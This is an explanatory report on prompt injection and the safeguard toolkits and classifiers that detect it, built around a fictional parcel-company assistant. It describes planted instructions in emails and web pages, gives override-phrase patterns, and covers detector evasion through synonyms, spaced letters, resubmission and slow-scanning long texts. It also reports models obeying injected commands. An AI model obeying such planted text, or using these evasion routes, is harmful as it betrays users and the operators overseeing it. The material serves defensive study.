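# Modular safeguards for language model applications, and the limits of attack detection once tools are added

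## Language model applications and the attacks on them

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and adding it to the end. A language model application is the ordinary software around such a model, such as the support chat on a shop's website or the button in an email program that drafts a reply. The company behind the application usually rents a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or runs one whose weights are public, rather than training its own. Its developers write the code that controls what text goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out.

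Most attacks on language model applications are carried out through text. Malicious text can make an assistant abandon the task its developers gave it, reveal text they meant to keep private or, if the assistant can take actions, send an email the user didn't request. Developers therefore often add safeguard components, which are packaged checks that inspect the application's input or output and often have "guardrail" or "scanner" in their names. How much protection these checks can provide depends largely on who wrote the malicious text and what the application can do after reading it.

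### An invented parcel company

The rest of this report uses one fictional example, in which a parcel company puts a support assistant on its website and later extends it twice.

At first the assistant uses the company's help pages to answer questions such as how long the depot holds a parcel or what an oversized package costs. Staff wrote those pages, so the customer is the only outsider whose words reach the model. A bad answer can do little more than embarrass the company or misquote a price.

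In the second stage, the assistant also reads emails sent to the customer support address and summarises them for staff. The assistant still produces only text, but anyone who knows the address can write to it, so a stranger can now influence what staff read about a complaint.

In the third stage, the company connects the assistant to its refund system and outgoing mail. The model can now issue a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a function, and the application runs that function. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore cause the company to lose money. Guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man on who should worry about such attacks includes both customer-facing chatbots and assistants with access to email and business systems.

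### One sequence of text

Suppose a customer of the third-stage assistant asks why her refund has not arrived. The application first collects the developers' standing instructions (be polite, discuss only parcels, refund at most the shipping fee), her question, two help pages that a search function selected, and her last email, which a tool fetched from the mailbox. It joins all of this into one text. A further step splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives only this list of numbers.

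OpenAI publishes a full specification of one such layout, harmony, and trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on it. Harmony sorts text into five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Each message begins with a reserved marker, followed by a short header naming the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. Each marker is a token with its own number, like any other token.

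In the specification's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence starts with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date. Next is a developer message, which contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and descriptions of three functions. The user's question follows. The model adds a line of reasoning and a tool call containing the city's name. The application runs the function and appends the result, sunny and 20 degrees, under a header with the function's name. It then feeds the entire sequence through the model again, and the model continues from the end.

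In the parcel company's version, a stranger's email takes the place of the temperature. Only the header distinguishes it from the developers' instructions, which appear a few hundred tokens earlier in the same list.

### Labels without enforcement

The header indicates a text's role and therefore its priority. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system text highest and tool text lowest. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the general convention that a model should treat text from a tool as information and never as instructions. But the model learned this ranking from examples during training, and no separate code checks that the model follows it.

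Developers solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and carelessly written ones insert the visitor's text directly into the query. A visitor who types the right characters can end the developer's query early and start a new one, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

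In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C argues that language models offer no obvious place for such a cure. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which gives only the initial of his surname. A model only computes each next token from all the tokens before it. Training it to rank instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and he concludes that a complete fix may never come. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof.

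In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2022) wished for an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two slots, and that instructions in the data slot could still take over. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. A course made in partnership with OpenAI advised putting punctuation marks around untrusted text, but this does not prevent the attacks either. Willison tested the advice in a May 2023 post, part of his series *Prompt injection* (2025), and his attack succeeded without using or altering the marks.

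Harmony's markers are more reliable than punctuation because the application controls them and the sender of an email does not. But the sender does control how the text sounds. Ye and colleagues tested whether the markers or the style matters more. They wrapped the same neutral web text in each of the five role labels and trained small classifiers, or probes, to identify the label from a model's internal activations. Then they gave the model gpt-oss-20b a conversation about gardening with every line marked as user text. For passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85 percent to reasoning and 2 percent to user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that text imitating a more trusted role tends to gain that role's authority. Probes need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can run this test only where the weights are public.

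### Who attacks and who pays

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. He also recorded that three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People flooded the bot with injections, and one of them got it to disclose its instructions.

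In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the application but leaves instructions where the model will read them. The paper demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser, and instructions on that page steered the model even when the user could not see them. Another delivery route in the paper is an email to an assistant that processes mail, which is the route that matters to the parcel company.

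Add jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, and there are four terms to keep apart.

| Term | What happens | Attacker | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A user openly asks for something the model's developer forbids, without any trick | The user | People outside the conversation, if the model complies |
| Jailbreak | A user tries to make the model break the rules set by its developer | The user | The same people, and the reputation of the model's developer |
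| Direct prompt injection | A user types text that tries to override the application's instructions | The user | The company that runs the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result | Someone outside the conversation | The user, the company, or others whose data it holds |

A customer who asks the parcel assistant how to get a banned item past the depot's scanner is making a harmful request. If the assistant refuses and he recasts the question as a scene in a novel, that is a jailbreak. Either could happen with any chatbot. A customer who types text meant to cancel the refund limit is attempting a direct prompt injection, and the company would lose money if it worked. A stranger who emails a complaint about a broken vase and hides in it a request for the assistant to provide customers'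 addresses is attempting an indirect prompt injection, and those customers may never learn about the email.

David C likens the model in this last case to a "confused deputy", a security term for a component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The privilege here is the right to issue a refund, which the assistant has and the stranger lacks.

It helps to classify a prompt injection as direct or indirect by who the attacker is rather than by how the instructions reach the model. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a website slips instructions into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. This counts as indirect injection because the user is the victim, even though the instructions arrive in the user's own message.

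Published work does not always define prompt injection and jailbreaking this way. Willison (2024) complained, in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. According to the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if it relies on joining trusted and untrusted text, which a jailbreak typed into a bare model does not. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a higher-ranking role. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about a set of safeguard components, uses "jailbreak" for a style of attack wherever it appears, including in a PDF that a stranger wrote. Papers may therefore differ on whether a detector's score on "jailbreaks" includes indirect attacks.

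### Why developers check from outside

Model makers train against these attacks, and the simpler ones now often fail. Ye and colleagues tested agents, which are models that work through a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. They had the agents summarise a web page with a fake user command hidden in it. Across 100 attacks, most of the models obeyed the command in 0 to 2 percent of cases, while gpt-oss-20b obeyed it in 26 percent.

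Subtler injections succeed much more often. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 215 office scenarios in which the user made a legitimate request and the attacker controlled only material such as emails, tickets and notes. The injections mostly avoided open commands and exploited whatever the request had left vague, such as where a summary should go. They succeeded in 32 percent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are probably high, because the attacker had up to five attempts, partial successes counted, and the scenarios had been filtered beforehand with a Claude Haiku model. Dingeto and Leeney therefore treat the rates as upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of the models. They work for StackOne, which releases its own guard model.

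A developer who rents a model therefore starts with one that resists attacks only some of the time, and usually cannot retrain it. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue for an additional check while the application runs. They cite a 2024 experiment by Wallace and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions. The model then followed the higher-ranked instructions considerably more often, but it still broke the order when harmless details of the format changed. With a check outside the model, an attack has to get past both. The check can also enforce rules that the model's developer did not know about, such as the parcel company's refund limit, and the application's developers can change it the same day. But if the check is itself a language model, it also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can write instructions to it too, as Willison noted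 in 2022. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed overlapping checks among its defences but called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a post that Willison reproduces. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce it.

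## Safeguard components and how they are combined

Products sold as guardrails work in very different ways but have a similar interface. A safeguard component receives a piece of text or a proposed action and returns a verdict, and the application then applies a remedy. Developers can combine components based on their inputs, verdicts and remedies without knowing how each component reaches its verdict.

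### Input, verdict and remedy

LLM Guard is an open-source Python toolkit from the security company Protect AI. In an example from Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a review on the site AppSec Santa, a developer passes a user's message through three of the toolkit's 15 input scanners. The scanning function returns a cleaned copy of the message, along with a pass or fail and a score from each scanner. It doesn't block anything, so the developer's own code has to stop the request if a scanner fails it.

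That line is easy to get wrong. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben's migration guide for the competing vendor Grepture, includes an example that treats the third returned item as the verdict. If Cankurt's order is correct, that item is a collection of scores. Python treats any non-empty collection as true, so the example would let every message through.

OpenAI's November 2025 documentation, *Prompt Injection Detection*, describes a check in which a second language model judges whether a tool call or tool result fits what the user asked for. The check returns the user's goal, the action under review, a confidence between 0 and 1 that the action departs from that goal, and the threshold the developer set. In the documented example, a weather lookup gets a confidence of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.7, so the check does not flag it.

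The developer decides what happens after a safeguard raises a flag. The parcel company could refuse the request, replace the model's reply with a stock sentence, hold a refund until an employee has reviewed it, or let everything through and keep a log. It could also redact personal data. For example, LLM Guard's Anonymize scanner replaces names and card numbers with placeholders before the model reads them, and a matching output scanner restores the real values in the reply.

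The Guardrails AI toolkit, made by a company of the same name, lets developers choose how to respond when each check fails. The toolkit logs the failure and then, depending on that choice, asks the model again, corrects the text, raises an exception (an error that the application's code must handle) or runs the developer's own function. The company recommends exceptions for complex applications because they give developers more choice about what to do next. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit can also return an exception, according to NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling*.

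Unlike safety training, these safeguard components don't change the model. They are harder to distinguish from permission rules, because both can stop a payment. Arcjet's *The best tools to detect and block prompt injection in production*, a guide from a vendor that sells one of the tools in it, separates the question of whether a text is hostile from the question of whether an operation is allowed. For example, a permission rule in the parcel company's refund system might reject any refund above the shipping fee, whether the request began with a customer, a manager or a sentence planted in an email. OpenAI's check on tool calls can also block a payment, but it relies on a model to judge whether the payment fits the conversation, and the model can be wrong.

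### Where a check can sit

When a customer asks the parcel assistant about her refund, the application can run checks at five points. The first three cover what the model reads: her question, the help pages that the search function selects, and the email that a tool fetches from the mailbox. The application can then check the tool call that would issue the refund, and the reply to the customer.

NeMo Guardrails calls its checks "rails" and groups them by these places, with execution rails covering both tool calls and tool results. It adds dialog rails, which steer the conversation along paths the developer has set. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common. In its table of uses, jailbreak protection is ticked only under input rails, and "agentic security" only under execution rails. A developer who thought of planted instructions as a kind of jailbreak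 might therefore scan the customer's question but not the stranger's email. Arcjet warns about the same gap and advises screening every retrieved passage and tool result as well as the user's message.

The point at which a check runs determines which remedies remain. Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate this with a travel-planning agent that opens a blog containing a planted instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. PromptGuard, a small classifier, scans the page first. If it flags the page, the pipeline drops it before it reaches the model, and the agent can continue planning the trip without that blog. If PromptGuard misses the instruction, a larger model called AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent has stopped planning the trip and begun to summarise the chat. By then the only remedy is to halt the agent. A later check has more evidence because it can examine how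 the agent responded to the text, but it interrupts legitimate work. The scenario is an illustration, and the attack is stopped only if one of the two checks succeeds.

Some applications fetch documents and call tools in code that no toolkit controls. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service for these applications. The service runs the configured checks on any text the developer sends and returns the result without generating a reply. The parcel company could send each email to this service before adding it to the model's input.

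### How the toolkits express a combination

Six toolkits that developers can build into their own software differ mainly in where they put the decision about what happens next.

| Toolkit | How the developer combines checks | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | A configuration file lists checks under each stage, and a special language, Colang, scripts conversations | A refusal message or an exception |
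| Guardrails AI | Each check is a "validator" with its own failure setting | A new attempt, a correction, an exception or custom code |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | Two Python lists, one for input and one for output | The application decides |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | A pipeline assigns scanners to the steps of an agent | The pipeline drops a page, halts the agent or rejects generated code |
| OpenAI Guardrails | A configuration file names each check, and for a judge also its model and threshold | A "tripwire" blocks the step |
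| any-guardrail (Mozilla.ai) | One interface covers many interchangeable detectors | The application decides |

NeMo Guardrails has the most ready-made components in this group. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 built-in rails, which a developer can attach under 86 names. The toolkit's default engine supports 80 of those names, and its other, faster engine supports 67.

The any-guardrail library makes detectors easy to swap because it reduces every detector's output to valid or invalid, but the detectors are not equally effective. In the post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten of them on emails and tables containing planted instructions. Sentinel caught 82 percent of the attacks in emails but 2 percent of those in tables, while PIGuard caught 96 percent in emails and 94 percent in tables. The harmless texts came from a separate dataset, not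 real mailboxes, so the test is weak evidence of how often either detector would flag an ordinary complaint.

The large cloud companies offer checks as a hosted service. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields has one check for user prompts and another for documents, and returns a result for the application to act on. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails includes a filter for prompt attacks and also accepts text from models that Amazon doesn't host. Databricks, a data platform company, lets developers pick a type of check from a menu and attach it to input or output. For custom checks, they can also choose between blocking and sanitising.

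Microsoft and Amazon charge for each unit of up to 1,000 characters, so scanning documents costs more than scanning chat messages. Arcjet calculates the cost of scanning a million inputs a month, averaging 2,500 characters each. At three units per input, the monthly bill is about $450 at Amazon's September 2026 price for content filters. It is about $240 through a different Amazon interface that prices attack detection separately.

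Vendors disagree about whether checks belong in the application's code. Ben argues for a gateway, a proxy that carries all traffic between the application and the model's provider, because a library runs only where a developer remembered to call it. Arcjet objects that such a proxy can't cover retrieved documents and tool results, because they don't arrive with the user's request. Each company sells the design it recommends. Arcjet's objection seems too strong, since the application includes the stranger's email in the text it sends to the model. The proxy therefore receives the email, as well as the model's tool call before the application runs it. But the proxy may lack information that the application has, such as which customer is logged in or whether her parcel has arrived.

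### What a second detector adds

Applications usually combine detectors because one may catch attacks that another misses. Suppose two detectors each have 80 percent recall, so each misses 20 percent of attacks, and each flags 1 percent of harmless texts. If the application flags a text when either detector does, an attack gets through only if both miss it. That happens for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent of attacks if their misses are independent, but for 20 percent if both miss the same attacks, in which case the second detector catches no additional attacks.

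False positives also increase. A harmless text passes only if both detectors pass it, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent, if their errors are independent. The false positive rate is therefore 1.99 percent, about double that of a single detector. A developer can instead flag a text only when both detectors flag it, which reduces false positives but misses more harmful texts.

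| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, identical errors | Harmless texts flagged, independent errors | Harmless texts flagged, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Flag if either flags | 4% | 20% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Flag only if both flag | 36% | 20% | 0.01% | 1% |

Two detectors' errors on attacks may overlap more or less than their errors on harmless texts. In a bad case, they miss the same attacks but flag different harmless emails. The company still misses 20 percent of attacks but annoys twice as many customers as with one detector.

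There is some reason to expect different detectors to miss the same attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reviewed widely used open-source detectors and found that all of them rely on some mix of hand-written patterns, trained classifiers and lookups of known attacks. He wrote a toolkit, prompt-shield, that adds other kinds of detectors, and tested it himself. On 339 harmless queries that deliberately contain attack vocabulary, one added detector raised the false positive rate from 0.9 to 3.8 percent, or by ten queries. On 56 harmless samples from another dataset, it added no false positives. The number of false positives a second detector adds therefore depends heavily on how customers write.

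Munirathinam's results also give some support to combining detectors. He built 50 business documents, 30 of which contained planted instructions that had been reworded. A detector based on writing style, which had made no errors on his earlier test set, caught none of the 30. Together with pattern matching and one more detector, it caught 22. His reported scores work out to two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents. In another test, he altered 20 attacks until they got past the writing-style detector, and the full toolkit still caught all 20. But the alterations targeted only that detector, and an attacker who knew about the whole toolkit would try to get past all of it.

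A single detector can cause the same rise in false positives if the application runs it on many segments of one text. Meta's Prompt Guard classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The whole text is then flagged as an attack if any segment is. If each harmless segment has an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, a harmless email of ten segments has a 9.6 percent chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

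A judge model can give different verdicts on the same input. Mozilla.ai ran a judge called FlowJudge three times on the same set of tool calls. The overall scores were nearly identical, but the runs often disagreed about individual calls. Their agreement was 0.26 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mozilla.ai notes that FlowJudge wasn't built for this task. If a judge is this inconsistent, an attacker whose email is blocked might get it through by sending it again.

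### Order and waiting time

Every check takes time, from milliseconds to seconds. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured 19.3 milliseconds for the smaller version of PromptGuard 2 and 92.4 milliseconds for the larger one, on a data-centre graphics processor. OpenAI's default judge in November 2025, GPT-4.1 mini, took a median of 1.5 seconds, and one check in twenty took longer than 2.6 seconds. A smaller judge isn't necessarily faster. GPT-5 nano took a median of 5.9 seconds, compared with 4.0 for the full GPT-5.

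If the application runs its checks in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one rather than for each in turn. This helps less with an agent, because the agent needs each tool result before it can decide on the next call. If the parcel assistant makes five tool calls and OpenAI's default judge checks every call and every result, the ten checks take about 15 seconds.

Checks that run in parallel shouldn't rewrite the text. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that if they do, the result can depend on which check finishes first. For example, one check might be masking a customer's address while another is still reading the message. NVIDIA recommends sequential runs for checks that rewrite text, and parallel runs mainly for checks that wait on an outside service.

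NeMo's faster engine can also start the main model before the input checks have finished. If a check flags the message, the engine cancels or discards the reply. In NVIDIA's example, 2 percent of an application's requests are unsafe. The model can start replying to the other 98 percent without waiting for the input checks, but the application's operator pays for some text that is never used. If the assistant has tools, the application must also hold back any tool call until the checks finish, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't always be undone.

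Another way to save time is a cascade, which runs a fast check first and a slow one later. Arcjet describes a common version that starts with a local pattern match taking under a millisecond, then has a model score the text, and then checks whether the action is permitted. If the pattern match flags a text, the application can stop there. Stopping early saves little time in ordinary use, because harmless texts still go through every check.

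A developer can reduce computation further by sending the slow judge only the texts that a fast detector flags. Suppose the detector has a low threshold and catches 95 percent of attacks but also flags 10 percent of harmless texts, while the judge catches 80 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 76 percent of attacks and flags only 0.1 percent of harmless texts, and the judge processes only one harmless text in ten. But even a perfect judge couldn't raise the cascade's detection rate above 95 percent, because it never receives the attacks that the detector misses.

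### When a check fails to answer

A check that runs on another server can time out or return an error. The application must then either continue without a verdict (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Toolkits differ in which they do by default.

Arcjet's basic function fails open after two seconds, while its connectors for two popular agent libraries fail closed unless the developer changes the setting. Arcjet says the two-second default is right for most uses but not for a refund. By default, the library from the security company Mend can let a request continue when a check fails to run, but a strict setting makes it raise an error instead. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* documents a gateway that fails closed. The first block or error cancels all the other checks, and the sender gets an error code.

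Whether the application fails open or closed changes the error rates. If 5 percent of checks time out regardless of the text, the detector with 80 percent recall and 1 percent false positives drops to 76 percent recall when the application fails open. When it fails closed, recall rises to 81 percent, but the application stops about 6 percent of harmless requests. A 5 percent timeout rate is plausible, because a two-second limit on OpenAI's default judge would have cut off more than 5 percent of checks. Timeouts may also depend on the text. If very long emails slow the detector down, an attacker can send one to get past a check that fails open. Arcjet advises developers to deliberately make the detector unreachable and see what each part of the application does.

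The parcel company can handle a timed-out check differently depending on the request. The assistant can still answer a question about opening hours, while a refund can wait for a member of staff.

### How components age

An attack detector needs maintenance because attackers change their methods and the software around it changes. Two well-known detectors, both from Protect AI, are no longer maintained.

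Rebuff combined hand-written rules, a judge model, a store of past attacks and hidden marker words that reveal leaks. Its own page called it a prototype that could not provide complete protection. Cankurt, in *Rebuff*, dates the last release to January 2024 and the project's archiving to 16 May 2025, and Arcjet gives the same date. Consistent with this, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, still listed Rebuff as open in mid-May 2025, with the last code change in August 2024.

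Protect AI had moved its work on prompt injection to LLM Guard. In June 2025, it still promised constant improvement in its *LLM Guard* documentation, though Cankurt lists no release after May 2025. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. Arcjet and Ben both report that the project's code became read-only on 9 July 2026, and Cankurt reports Protect AI's statement that it no longer develops or maintains the toolkit or the trained models behind it. A team that had followed Protect AI from Rebuff to LLM Guard needed a second replacement within 14 months. Arcjet and Grepture both have something to gain from this news, but Cankurt, whose review points readers to free alternatives, agrees that the project is archived.

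LLM Guard still installs and runs, so its age is easy to overlook, but Ben reports that it no longer receives security fixes, patterns for new kinds of passwords and access keys, or retrained detectors. A fork, meaning a copy that other developers maintain, can provide some of these updates. The listed fixes in one fork, LLM Guard Rails, include one for a known vulnerability in a component that LLM Guard uses to mask personal data. But updating the surrounding software doesn't enable the old injection detector to recognize new attacks, so somebody would have to retrain or replace it.

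An update to a maintained toolkit can also surprise users by changing what a setting does. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, written for version 0.21.0 of NeMo Guardrails, states that the faster engine raises an error at startup if the configuration contains a check it can't run. In NVIDIA's later documentation, the toolkit instead switches to the default engine and issues a warning. The checks still run, but perhaps no longer in parallel, and a developer who missed the warning might notice only that the assistant had become slower. NVIDIA has added a setting that restores the error.

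## How a detector recognises an attack

Suppose the parcel company receives two emails about broken vases. A customer asks for a refund, tells staff to ignore her previous message because it gave the wrong parcel number, and asks them to send the confirmation to her work address. A stranger sends a similar complaint, but near the end politely asks whoever handles the message to reply with the names and addresses of the other customers on that delivery route. The stranger's email doesn't mention instructions, rules or AI.

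A good detector would pass the customer's email and flag the stranger's. Most detectors score the text and compare the score with a threshold. Some search for known wording, some are small trained classifiers, some are language models prompted to act as judges, and some use a language model's internal activations. Both emails are invented, so how each detector would handle them is inferred from its design.

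### Patterns and rules

The simplest detectors search for wording that their authors have seen in earlier attacks. Most use regular expressions, each of which can describe many similar strings. For example, one expression could match "ignore" or "disregard" followed within a few words by "previous" or "earlier". The author gives each expression a severity, and the detector combines the severities of the expressions that match, for instance by reporting the highest. Early versions of Munirathinam's toolkit, prompt-shield, worked this way.

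Pattern matching needs no special hardware and adds almost no delay. Its verdicts are easy to explain, because the developer can see which expression matched which words. When a new attack circulates, a developer can write an expression for it the same day. Meta's LlamaFirewall includes a scanner for such custom expressions. Pattern matching mainly requires people's time, to add expressions and remove those that catch innocent text.

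The expression above gets both emails wrong. It flags the customer's email, which mentions ignoring her previous message, and passes the stranger's. Requiring the word "instructions" nearby would clear the customer's email, but an attacker could then write "guidance" instead or switch to another language. No stricter version of the expression would catch the stranger's email, because it contains no override. Munirathinam's expressions caught about 92 percent of open overrides in three public collections of attacks, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler planted instructions without override words.

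A lookup of known attacks depends less on exact words. It uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score is the similarity between the incoming text and the closest attack in a stored collection. A reworded attack may still be close to the original, but the lookup can't catch an attack whose meaning is unlike any in the collection. The stranger's email probably resembles ordinary complaints more than it resembles any stored attack.

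Munirathinam also adapted a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. His detector lines up the incoming words with known attack phrases and uses a table of related words to give partial credit for synonyms. An attacker who knows the table can choose synonyms it lacks, and when Munirathinam simulated such an attacker, detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none.

None of these methods represents who wrote a text, whom the writer was addressing or what the assistant could do in response. The company can compensate a little by applying stricter rules to emails than to its own help pages, but the rules still can't distinguish a customer who wants to correct her own address from a stranger who wants to change somebody else's.

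### PromptGuard 2, a small trained classifier

A trained classifier learns its patterns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. One widely used example is PromptGuard 2, which Meta released in two sizes in April 2025. Each starts from a DeBERTa model, an openly licensed language model from Microsoft. Like other BERT-family models, DeBERTa reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate text. It had already learned general knowledge of language, and Meta fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to label texts as benign or malicious.

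The larger PromptGuard 2 model has 86 million parameters and uses a multilingual version of DeBERTa. The smaller one has 22 million and uses DeBERTa-xsmall, which has no multilingual version, so the smaller model does worse outside English. These counts leave out the table that converts tokens into vectors. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* lists another 192 million parameters in that table for version 1 of the classifier, which had the same base model as the larger version 2. Even with the table included, the model is much smaller than the language models it protects, and a developer can run it without a graphics processor.

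According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, the training data combines known attacks with public collections of web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions for language models. Meta added synthetic attacks and attacks that its testers had used against earlier versions. The ordinary instructions matter because a classifier that saw instructions only in attacks could learn to treat every instruction as an attack.

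For each text, the classifier produces two numbers, called logits, one for each label. A formula called softmax turns them into a probability. If f_b is the benign logit and f_m the malicious one, then:

p(malicious) = exp(f_m) / (exp(f_b) + exp(f_m))

This probability is the score. Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives example scores of 0.001 for a greeting and 1.000 for a message that openly tells the model to ignore its instructions.

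#### The energy-based loss

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for each example is −log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. When the classifier already gets an example right, this loss keeps shrinking as the two logits move further apart but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the outputs to extremes. The classifier can then fit the harmless texts in its training data too closely and raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text.

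Meta's remedy comes from research on image classifiers. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted to detect images unlike those in the training data, and found that softmax probabilities were a poor guide. They used a quantity called energy instead. For a classifier with K labels, it is:

E(x) = −T · log[exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)]

Here x is the input, f₁ to f_K are its logits and T is a constant that can be set to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall size. Two invented texts show the difference for a classifier with two labels and T = 1:

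| Benign logit | Malicious logit | Probability of malicious | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0.25% | −3.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25% | −10.0 |

Both texts get the same probability, but the one in the second row has a much lower energy. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to widen this gap. They added two penalties to cross-entropy:

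L = cross-entropy + λ · (average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over familiar inputs + average of max(0, m_out − E(x))² over unfamiliar inputs)

Training penalises a familiar input if its energy is above the limit m_in, and an unfamiliar input if its energy is below the limit m_out. This pushes the energies of familiar inputs down and those of unfamiliar inputs up. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalties.

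Meta modified this loss for PromptGuard 2 and describes the result in words, without a formula. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the training adds to cross-entropy a penalty for large negative energies on benign prompts. One formula that would fit this description applies Liu and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar inputs to benign prompts:

L = cross-entropy + λ · average of max(0, m − E(x))² over benign prompts

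If m were −5, the text with energy −3 would get no penalty, and the text with energy −10 would get a penalty of 25 before multiplying by λ. Extreme outputs on harmless text would do little to lower the classifier's loss, and it would produce them mainly for text that resembles known attacks. Meta reports that such text now reliably gets the highest scores, even in kinds of material the classifier hasn't seen, and credits the new loss with a large gain in recall at a low false positive rate.

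#### Tokenization and cost

An attacker can also exploit how the classifier splits text into tokens. If he puts spaces between the letters of a word, the classifier receives a series of single letters instead of the token it learned to associate with attacks, but a large language model may still be able to read the word. Meta changed PromptGuard 2's tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and other ways of breaking words into fragments. A tokenizer could do this by removing stray spaces before it splits the text.

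The improved larger model is as fast as version 1, taking 92.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor to scan a text of the maximum length, 512 tokens. The smaller version 2 model takes about a fifth of that time. Groq, a company that hosts models for others, charges $0.03 per million tokens for the smaller model, according to Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. At about four characters per token, scanning a million emails of 2,500 characters would cost around $19, compared with $240 to $450 for Amazon's hosted filters. This comparison covers only price, not how many attacks each service catches.

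The classifier scores each segment of a long email separately, so it can't use the opening to interpret a sentence at the end. If a split falls in the middle of a planted sentence, each part may look harmless, but a developer can reduce this risk by making the segments overlap.

### Why version 2 gave up on goal hijacking

PromptGuard 2 is designed to detect fewer kinds of attack than version 1, which also targeted goal hijacking. In goal hijacking, planted text diverts a model to another task, often without explicitly telling it to ignore its instructions. The stranger's request for addresses is an example.

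Version 1 had three labels: "jailbreak" for text that openly tries to override the model's instructions or training, "injection" for out-of-place instructions addressed to a language model, and "benign" for everything else. Meta recommended checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users should be free to give instructions. For web pages and tool results, it recommended adding the probabilities of "injection" and "jailbreak", assuming that such material wouldn't normally contain anything like a prompt. In Meta's example, a tool result reporting a successful login scored 0.02, while one telling the assistant to send the user to a particular website to reset their password scored 0.97.

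This assumption fails for the parcel company's mailbox. Customers write to ask for things, and the customer with the broken vase makes three requests in one email. Meta's sample code describes the combined score as the probability that a text contains any embedded instructions, "malicious or benign". A filter based on that score could easily flag the customer's email as well as the stranger's.

The classifier received only the text, so it couldn't always tell whether a request was an attack. A request to send a confirmation to a different address might be legitimate or a thief's attempt to divert a refund, depending on who sent it and what the assistant was supposed to do. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that trying to detect goal hijacking without this context led to too many false positives. In its description of version 2 of the classifier, Meta calls the old objective "too broad to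 be useful".

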